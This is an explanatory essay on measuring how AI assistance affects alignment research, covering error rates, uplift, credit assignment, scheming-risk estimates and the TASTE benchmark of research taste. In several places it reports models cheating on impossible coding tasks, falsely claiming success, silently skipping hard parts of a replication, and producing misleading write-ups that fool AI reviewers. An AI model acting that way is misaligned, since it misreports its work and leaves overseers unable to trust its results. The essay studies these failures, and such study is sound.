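# Measuring whether AI assistance helps or harms alignment research

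## What AI assistance in alignment research is, and what there is to measure

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers at AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits do this work, and they now use AI for much of it, from polishing a paragraph to running a whole series of experiments. AI assistance means any such use. Whether it makes the research faster, better or worse is an open question, as is whether a good idea or a mistake in a finished piece of work came from the human or the AI. The answers depend on what the research produces and what is measured.

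Alignment research produces several kinds of output. Experiments might test whether a new training method makes a model less likely to lie. Evaluations are standard tests of behaviour, such as the public benchmarks MASK, for deception, and HarmBench, for harmful requests wrapped in a trick prompt. Proofs establish properties of a system or procedure from stated assumptions. Conceptual arguments address questions that nobody can yet test, such as what alignment would mean for a system far more capable than its overseers. Safety assessments combine all of these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the assessment as the final product: an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate should be calibrated, so that among systems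 with a stated risk of 5%, about one in twenty is scheming. A developer may deploy a system on the basis of this assessment, so a small mistake in a benchmark can lead to a harmful deployment.

Editing is the lightest kind of help. Some researchers dictate a rough draft, have a language model tidy the transcript, and correct the result by hand. AI systems also search the literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), four "librarian" agents surveyed earlier methods before any experiment began. Coding help is now routine at the large companies. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase in May. Another Claude instance checks each proposed change for bugs before it is merged.

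The most autonomous form of assistance is the automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine of these agents work on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents worked in parallel, shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate scorer. Chen and colleagues later built a similar system for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent picked a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score.

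Humans still chose the problem and the scoring rule in both projects. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as typical of an early stage of automation, in which people set the targets and judge what the evidence shows overall. They also point out that the agents' work takes more judgement than it appears to. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript, and those small decisions affect the larger judgement that a human makes afterwards.

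### Three kinds of alignment work

The most useful division of the field for measurement comes from the research organisation Forethought. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, and expects AI to take them over at different speeds.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given an idea of what the researchers are aiming at. Its quality is the easiest to check, because someone else can rerun the code or try the method on data the original researcher never saw. For this reason, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from their agents. But a successful rerun doesn't show whether the result measures what people care about, which is harder to check.

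Cotton-Barratt classes the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, meaning theoretical or judgement-driven work on what alignment requires and how to reach or measure it. In current practice, this design work is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them, but it is easy to imagine agents automating the rest of the experimental work without automating the design. Wen and colleagues, approaching the question from the practical side, similarly concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

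Conceptual research lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Experimental research also involves conceptual thinking, but experiments can test the ideas. For example, a biologist who suspects that two laboratories are measuring different things under one name can run a further experiment to check. When a threat model concerns systems that do not exist yet, experts can only consider and debate the argument, and they may still disagree afterward. Proofs are a partial exception because there are clear criteria for whether a stated theorem has been proved, though not for whether it captures anything important about real systems.

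Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing the data that will train it or monitoring it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. Chen and colleagues did a small amount of direct work when they had Claude Sonnet 5 carry out alignment training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Direct work succeeds if this one system behaves better, so a method can succeed even if it would fail on every other model. But nobody can safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Testers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

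They also need to define "better". The 2026 conference paper *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment under one conception and be counterproductive under another. A finding that AI help made a model "more aligned" therefore depends on the proxy and the conception of alignment used. A finding that AI help speeds up experiments is weak evidence about its effect on conceptual work, which has no agreed score.

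### Speed, quality and escaped errors

People who ask whether AI "helps" research usually have one of three quantities in mind. Speed is how long a piece of work takes, or how much a team finishes in a given time. Quality depends on whether the question matters, the method suits it, and the conclusions follow. The number of escaped errors is how many remain in the work after review.

Escaped errors are in principle part of quality, but judges' quality scores don't reliably reflect them, because an error that got past the reviewers will often get past the judges as well. A well-written report with a hidden flaw can therefore score higher than a clumsy one without it.

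AI can speed up a researcher's work without advancing the research much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about the speed of their work and its value. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it may hardly matter to the project.

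A team can work faster with AI and still let more errors through review. In an invented example, a team finishes four reports a year without AI. Each draft contains five errors, and the reviewers catch 80% of them. With AI, the team finishes twelve reports a year, with three errors in each draft. It has no more reviewers than before, so each report gets a third of the attention and the reviewers catch only half of the errors.

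| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports finished in a year | 4 | 12 |
| Errors in each draft | 5 | 3 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Escaped errors per report | 1 | 1.5 |
| Escaped errors in the year | 4 | 18 |

The number of errors left in the year's reports after review is the number of reports, times the errors per draft, times the share that reviewers miss, or 12 × 3 × 0.5 = 18. Output has tripled, and each draft contains 40% fewer errors. A panel that graded the reports for clarity and scope might well prefer the new ones. But the average report now has 50% more errors after review, and anyone who bases a safety assessment on the whole year's work relies on reports with 18 errors in total, up from 4. To keep the yearly total at 4, reviewers would have to catch 89% of the errors, a higher share than they caught when they had three times as long for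 each report.

A plain count also gives a wrong date in a literature review the same weight as a leak of test questions into training data, so a study of escaped errors should grade each one by its effect on the conclusion.

### The same project with and without AI

For any of the three quantities, let Y₁ be its value when the researchers have AI and Y₀ its value when the same people do the same project without it. The causal effect of AI is the difference Y₁ − Y₀, or for speed, the ratio of the two times. A person's change in speed or quality is usually called uplift. A project happens only once, so one of the two values is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and every method of measuring AI assistance is a way of estimating the missing value.

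The methods differ in where they get the estimate. In a randomised trial, it comes from other tasks or other people, with access to AI assigned at random. In a comparison of agents with human researchers, it comes from what the humans achieved on the same problem. Surveys rely on people imagining it, which they do badly. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. The estimate can also come from a language model. In a February 2026 pilot, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with a coding agent and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI.

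The words "the same project" are a problem for all of these, because AI changes which work people take on. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. But the company gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the realistic alternative was to leave the errors in place, and the fixes did not save four years of labour. Epoch AI, a research group that made a similar estimate from the records of a software project, treats its figure for time saved as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

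In a May 2026 note on task substitution, METR (2026) turns the point into an inequality. Call the tasks that fill a typical day before AI the old tasks, and those that fill a typical day afterwards the new tasks. Then

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four thinking, and AI makes coding four times as fast but doesn't speed up thinking. The same work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.6. If the researcher still splits an eight-hour day equally, the day now yields what used to take sixteen hours of coding and four of thinking, an uplift of 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. Neither figure measures the change in the value of the research, which requires a rule for combining code and thinking. METR's Kwa (2026) starts from a standard rule in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function,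 which for an equal split of time multiplies the square roots of the two amounts. Four times the code with the same amount of thinking then gives an uplift of √4 = 2. The same researcher using the same AI system therefore has an uplift of 1.6, 2 or 2.5 depending on the question, even without measurement error.

### Whose contribution, whose error

Assigning credit and blame within a project requires the same kind of comparison. The human's or the AI's contribution is whatever would be missing from the finished work, or different in it, if that party had not acted. An error is due to the human or the AI if the finished work would not contain it without that party's actions.

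Under these definitions, the shares need not add up to 100%. If an agent proposes a faulty honesty test and the researcher approves it without checking it carefully, the error would not have happened without both of them, so each is fully a cause. If the researcher would have made the same mistake alone, AI assistance added no error, even though a log would correctly show that the AI wrote the faulty line.

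We also need to specify what "had not acted" means, since something else would have taken the absent party's place. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested the value of human direction to their agents. They compared thirty runs that started from an idea written by an experienced researcher with thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This comparison tests only who should pick the starting point. As they point out, it does not test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents had read the same research literature beforehand.

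The percentage of text or code written by AI measures neither what the AI contributed nor what errors it made. Suppose an agent writes 950 of the 1,000 lines of code for an honesty test, and a researcher writes the other 50, including a line that selects questions the model has already seen in training. The researcher's error makes the result worthless, even though the AI wrote 95% of the code. Now suppose the researcher writes all 1,000 lines and an AI reviewer points out the problem in time. The AI wrote none of the code, but the result would not have been valid without its review.

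Real percentages also depend on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, estimated the AI share of merged code at the company at around half, and closer to 90% if throwaway scripts were also counted. AI makes low-value code easier to produce, which raises the share while adding little to output. Kwa adds that AI may use more lines for the same job. Labels on prose can also miss AI's contribution. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site that carries some writing on AI safety, now scans each new post and labels it with the level of AI writing it contains. An author who took the central argument from a model and reworded it could still get a label for human writing.

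## The theoretical case that AI could add errors nobody catches

Researchers can count escaped errors only if someone eventually finds them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in parts of alignment research, nobody may find them until a dangerous system is in use, and that handing the research to AI agents is likely to make this worse. Their argument assumes the agents have no hidden aims, so possible deliberate sabotage would be an additional risk.

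### Tasks that people misjudge

The argument starts by placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Examples include proving a stated theorem and writing the code for a specified experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few people could write down exactly what makes it one. The concern is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more judges would average out random mistakes, but not a bias that all the judges share.

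One example Bowkis and colleagues give from the history of science is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without evidence, and physics gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 exposed the mistake. This kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

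In alignment research, the test that would expose a mistake may itself cause a disaster. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants an AI system to make money can try it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and then on raising the value of a whole business. Each step measures the goal more directly, and even a reckless company could survive some failures. There may be no such middle steps for aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The only options may be to deploy it or to rely on proxies, such as whether reviewers think the research looks good, that may not track what matters.

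Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do these tasks well the first time. They consider two of the tasks especially important for a safety assessment: judging what a proxy implies about a system's alignment, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

### Errors in one result and errors in combining results

An output-level failure is an undetected mistake in a single piece of research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training rewards some wrong answers where human judgement is systematically flawed. Later reviewers of the agents' work are likely to share the blind spots of the people whose approval was used in training.

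Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, which made the false reports easy to catch, so these figures are only weak evidence about errors that nobody catches.

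A mistake can also spread if agents start to design their own metrics. If a metric has a hidden flaw, every later project that optimises against it inherits the flaw.

An aggregation-level failure can happen even when every paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. If all ten assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once. The researchers give no figures, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

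Suppose the system has a one-half chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that a scheming system gets ten favourable papers is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

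P(scheming | ten favourable papers) = (1/1,024) ÷ (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the results come out favourable whatever the system is like. The chance that a scheming system gets ten favourable papers is now 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.2008, so

P(scheming | ten favourable papers) = 0.2008 ÷ 1.2008 ≈ 17%.

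| Favourable papers | Probability of scheming, independent papers | Probability of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

Further papers of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 16.7%. The ten papers provide only as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones. Testing the assumption would be far more useful. If a check cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would leave a 2% probability of scheming.

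Real correlations are harder to see. They can come from the agents' shared training, human reviewers' shared biases, or the methods of the whole field. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. A developer could avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

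The calculation also shows that the argument needs another premise, that people will discount AI-written research too little. A reader who knows about the shared assumption will correctly arrive at 17%. This reader has gained little from ten papers but isn't overconfident. The danger comes from a reader who believes the 0.1%. If people give AI-written research little weight, hidden errors will mostly make them less productive and won't lead them to approve a system wrongly.

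### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains systematic, undetected errors, but they give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones.

Optimisation pressure is the reason with the most direct support. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes something similar in daily use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On tasks that are hard to check, the models' work seemed to be improving faster in appearance than in substance. In a small project to reproduce a published finding, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts, typically the harder ones, and didn't mention this in its output. This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience on tasks near the limit of what the models could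 do, and the post predicts much less of this behaviour in ordinary software work.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, meaning errors that a human would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check file names. Some alien mistakes are glaring, though, so the strength of this argument depends on how often they occur where reviewers don't look.

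The agents' errors are likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because copies of one model share weights, training and data. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of AI-written papers also has more room for hidden dependencies, and reviewers have less time for each paper. A solution for aligning superintelligence may rely on arguments that humans can't follow, in which case reviewers could not identify the errors. This last reason concerns future systems, and there is little evidence about it yet.

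None of the five shows that AI puts more errors into drafts. At the catch rates in the earlier invented example, 80% without AI and 50% with it, AI-written work would still contain fewer errors after review if its drafts started with less than 40% as many as drafts written without AI. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Even if it contained fewer, those errors could do more harm if they all biased the results in the same direction.

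### Plausible but shallow work

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, criticises a research programme that tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are hostile. Wentworth thinks most of the risk comes instead from "slop", or output that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem.

In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds an AI system of roughly human ability and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system gives a plausible but flawed answer. The company can't safely test the answer by building the superintelligence, and its alignment team has worked only on much weaker systems, so nobody notices the flaw and the company goes ahead. In one variant, the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal. This doesn't help, because an argument that sounds good to these researchers is easier to find than a real solution.

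Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) traces the problem to the user's ignorance. Wentworth compares the user to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. A client who doesn't know what is possible can't distinguish a real expert from a confident fraud. Trial and error doesn't help either, because the client would have to notice that something had gone wrong. Wentworth recommends that users learn more about aligning very capable systems, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

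The main reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. A commenter on the 2023 post argues that if this were mostly false, someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a post from February 2025, warns that checking could be only slightly easier. It cites a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how fast AI would take off, which left many people confused about who was right. Each point seems correct for some tasks. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but judging a forecast about systems that do not exist may be nearly as hard as making it.

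A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 post asked whether AI systems that elegantly solve old puzzles in physics or biology would really produce slop in alignment. The reply was that the same systems could do both. Where work is hard to verify, evaluators have predictable biases, and training favours output that appeals to those biases. AI systems already do their most impressive work in areas such as mathematics and programming, where work is easiest to check. If this is right, success in those areas is weak evidence of how well AI would do conceptual alignment research.

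### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to understand string theory, or can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements use both kinds of evaluation. We usually have good evidence that human colleagues are trying to get things right, but Carlsmith notes that we may have less for AI systems. Reading that is careful enough for a colleague's paper might therefore not be enough for an agent's.

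For AI, evaluating the process mostly means finding out how a system's performance carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose researchers can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a system on level 1, see how well it does on level 2, and use the result to predict its performance on level 3. They can also study its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. The weakness of such predictions, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, is that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it.

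Carlsmith expects this to matter more for conceptual research than for empirical research. He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because mathematics and experiments could test it.

He thinks empirical work is safer to automate, for several reasons. People have a fairly strong record of evaluating experimental science, whereas disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasting last a long time. Alignment researchers also have unusually good experimental access, since they can alter a model's internals and rerun experiments at computer speed. And because companies want to automate biology and other sciences with similar evaluation problems, there is money for solving those problems.

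Automated empirical research could then help with conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on evaluation methods, for example by testing whether a debate between two AI systems leads an uninformed judge to an answer the experimenters already know. Carlsmith is also aiming only for AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not for superintelligence. He leaves open whether conceptual work will be harder to automate, and he finds current models decent at philosophy.

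The weak point is the boundary between the two kinds of work. Carlsmith grants that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine diverse evidence into a judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents make small decisions while running experiments, and the judgement of risk depends on those decisions too.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that researchers can automate much of alignment research without first solving the hard fuzzy tasks, because progress in many areas is already measurable. For training a strong model with weak supervision, the metric is the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model that a method closes. For released models, researchers can use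 automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a separate model judges the result.

Leike adds that alignment researchers will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field. They need only a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Research taste, the skill of choosing what is worth pursuing, currently takes very little of researchers' time. If agents lack it, they could try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

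Later work supports part of this. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can make progress on measurable alignment failures, but cautioned that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't really understand.

Taste takes up a small share of research time, but this is a better argument about speed than about errors. A researcher may spend an hour choosing a metric and a month on the experiments, and the wrong metric can make the whole month's work worthless. Replication doesn't help if every run uses the same flawed metric. An unsigned comment below Leike's essay argues that the whole workflow involves judgement, including what an agent plots and which patterns it flags, so people can't separate out the fuzzy parts and check only those.

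AI systems can also check each other's work, which would ease the shortage of reviewers. In Redwood Research's experience, a separate copy of the model assesses relatively straightforward work reasonably well when prompted to be critical. AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating unless told to look for it. Occasionally, a misleading write-up convinced even a reviewer whose instructions named the exact type of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated also tended to accomplish less but look better, which weakened the link between the reviewer's scores and real progress. So AI review probably catches many ordinary errors, but it can't yet replace an independent check on the hardest ones.

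### Observations that would bear on the premises

Several premises on both sides are empirical, and different observations would count for or against each of them.

| Premise | Observation in favour | Observation against |
|---|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge some alignment research | Experts confidently agree on verdicts that later results overturn | Experts' mistakes point in no consistent direction |
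| AI errors are harder to catch | Reviewers who don't know the source find a smaller share of AI errors than of equally serious human errors | They find the same share or more |
| AI errors are more correlated | Separate agents repeat the same mistake more often than separate human teams | The agents' mistakes vary as much as the humans' |
| Training improves appearance more than substance | Newer models' work gets higher scores from quick review, but slow and thorough checks find as many errors | Both measures improve together |
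| People discount AI research too little | On questions with known answers, readers of many AI papers become overconfident | Their confidence matches how often they are right |
| Skill on checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-check ones | Agents trained on easier problems do well on harder ones whose answers only the testers know | Performance falls, while the work looks equally convincing |

All of these tests need cases where someone knows the truth but the people being tested do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that a model has never seen. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a simpler test, which gives safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we should expect them to miss complex ones too, but catching the simple flaws would not prove that they would catch complex ones. The post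 adds that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

Redwood Research's post also gives a 70% chance that by April 2027 developers will have greatly reduced the overselling and cheating it describes, on tasks like those it covers, and a 45% chance that they will have virtually eliminated them. But it predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. If the behaviour disappeared there too, the case for optimisation pressure would be much weaker.

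The premise that alignment lacks safe feedback is harder to test. Griffin connects it to disagreements about how much we can learn about superhuman systems from today's experiments, and how gradually one generation of models leads to the next. Researchers could record their predictions of what an alignment method will do in the next model and compare them with what happens. A series of correct predictions would support relying on experiments across small steps in capability. It would be much weaker evidence about a large jump, or about a solution that no human can follow.

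## How reliably people and models judge alignment research

For most alignment research, the only way to tell whether one piece of work is better than another is to ask experts, who often disagree. How often they disagree determines how large a study of AI assistance has to be, and whether it can reach a conclusion.

The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research taste that tests whether AI models can pick out the safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton had difficulty finding proposals on which the researchers agreed with each other, which they needed to build the test.

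### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from 93 that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. For each of these, the model inferred questions that might have prompted it, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, Baig and colleagues had 45 questions with three proposals each.

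Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals. Each had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone. They then spent an hour in pairs discussing their disagreements about those proposals, and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Inter-rater agreement here means how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

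| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement from 53% to 68% compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and confidence alone made little difference to it, since strongly confident researchers agreed with the others only 59% of the time before discussion. Confidence may be a better guide to agreement after discussion because defending an opinion to a colleague shows people whether they have good reasons for it. But the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

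Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores to see whether a second opinion would do as well as a conversation. Agreement was 57%, no better than before. They take this as a sign that discussion adds information, but the averaged group had only 44 comparisons, so chance could explain the gap.

A model, Fable 5, sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More reading time would probably resolve many of these. It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 5% were disputes about how well a proposal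 answered its question, and 19% had other causes.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

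That figure is an estimate, because most of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Dropping surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule gave figures between 70% and 82%.

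The 77% comes from unusually clear cases, so it shouldn't be read as the rate at which experts can identify the better of any two proposals. The labels also mostly reflect the taste of three researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92.

### Nineteen models, most of them near chance

Each model read two proposals and the instructions the researchers had received, then predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues tested each pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the answers. Of the nineteen models, Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%.

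With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With nineteen models tested, one score at the upper edge of chance would not be surprising. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But the ranking of the models is sensitive to what they are asked. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own.

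The gap between models and experts is uncertain too. Four proposals still appear ten times each in the benchmark. On the 52 pairs that don't include them, the experts' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

One pattern in the models' mistakes is positional bias. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points on average, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to score worse. Part of this shift is random, since the answers also changed when a model saw the same pair twice in the same order.

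The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, this consideration drove 42% of the models' written justifications, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions but only 31% of those with the same question. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the same-question pairs. There are only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the written justifications also suggest that the models gave this consideration too much weight.

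Models and researchers seem to value different things. Baig and colleagues asked the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's importance judgments had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences, but only 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Its novelty judgments had a correlation of 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the researchers'. Fable 5 apparently recognised the novelty that researchers liked, but gave novelty little weight in its own preferences.

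Newer models did not do reliably better. Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models released between October 2025 and July 2026. The oldest, Haiku 4.5, scored 56%, and the newest, Opus 5, scored 51%. Seven scored below 50%. A score below chance may be bad luck, but it could also mean that a model consistently judges the opposite way from the researchers. This may be true of Opus 5, which agreed with them on only 22% of the pairs that shared a question when it could see that question.

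A serious objection to all of these comparisons is that the judges had little time. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, whereas a supervisor choosing a four-month project would normally take longer. The models also worked quickly, from the text alone, and unlike the researchers they could not revise their scores after talking to a colleague. TASTE is therefore good evidence that models don't predict researchers' quick judgements well, but much weaker evidence that models would choose worse projects, because it contains no results from carrying out the proposals.

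### What noisy judging costs

Suppose a study collects pairs of research outputs, one produced with AI assistance and one without, and asks a judge which is better. The researchers want to know p, the share of pairs in which the AI-assisted output is truly better, but they observe only the share in which the judge prefers it.

Let a be the probability that a judge picks the better output. Two independent judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

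g = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives a = ½(1 + √(2g − 1)). Agreement of 68% implies that each judge is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies 62%.

The judge prefers the AI-assisted work either correctly, when it is better, or mistakenly, when it is worse. The observed share is

s = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½).

Judges' mistakes pull the observed preference rate for AI-assisted work towards 50%. If the AI-assisted work is better in 60% of pairs, judges who are right 80% of the time will prefer it in only 56%.

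The number of pairs a study needs depends on how far s is from one half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1.96 ÷ (s − ½)² pairs. With p = 0.6, this simplifies to 196 ÷ (2g − 1).

| Agreement between judges | Accuracy of each judge | Observed share preferring AI-assisted work | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 196 |
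| 83% | 91% | 58% | 297 |
| 77% | 87% | 57% | 363 |
| 68% | 80% | 56% | 544 |
| 59% | 71% | 54% | 1,089 |
| 53% | 62% | 52% | 3,270 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Halving the true advantage, from 60% to 55% of pairs, multiplies every number in the last column by four.

In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the judges also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they would have produced a tie whichever side was better. The tie therefore doesn't show that the model's proposals were as good as those of professional researchers. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

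If the benchmark's labels are 87% accurate, as 77% agreement implies, even a perfect model would match only 87% of them. Fable 5's score of 60% would then correspond to being right about 64% of the time.

Keeping only strongly confident verdicts only slightly reduces the total number a study must collect. Such verdicts made up 65 of 353 comparisons after discussion. At that rate, getting the 544 needed would take nearly 3,000 verdicts in total, compared with 3,270 without any filter. Discarding data makes sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels, but it is riskier in a study of AI assistance because the discarded pairs may differ from those kept.

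Using several judges on each pair helps more when the research takes more work than the judging. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time, and the study needs about 310 pairs instead of 544, but about 940 verdicts. This is worthwhile for projects that take months, though few organisations could produce even 310 pairs of those.

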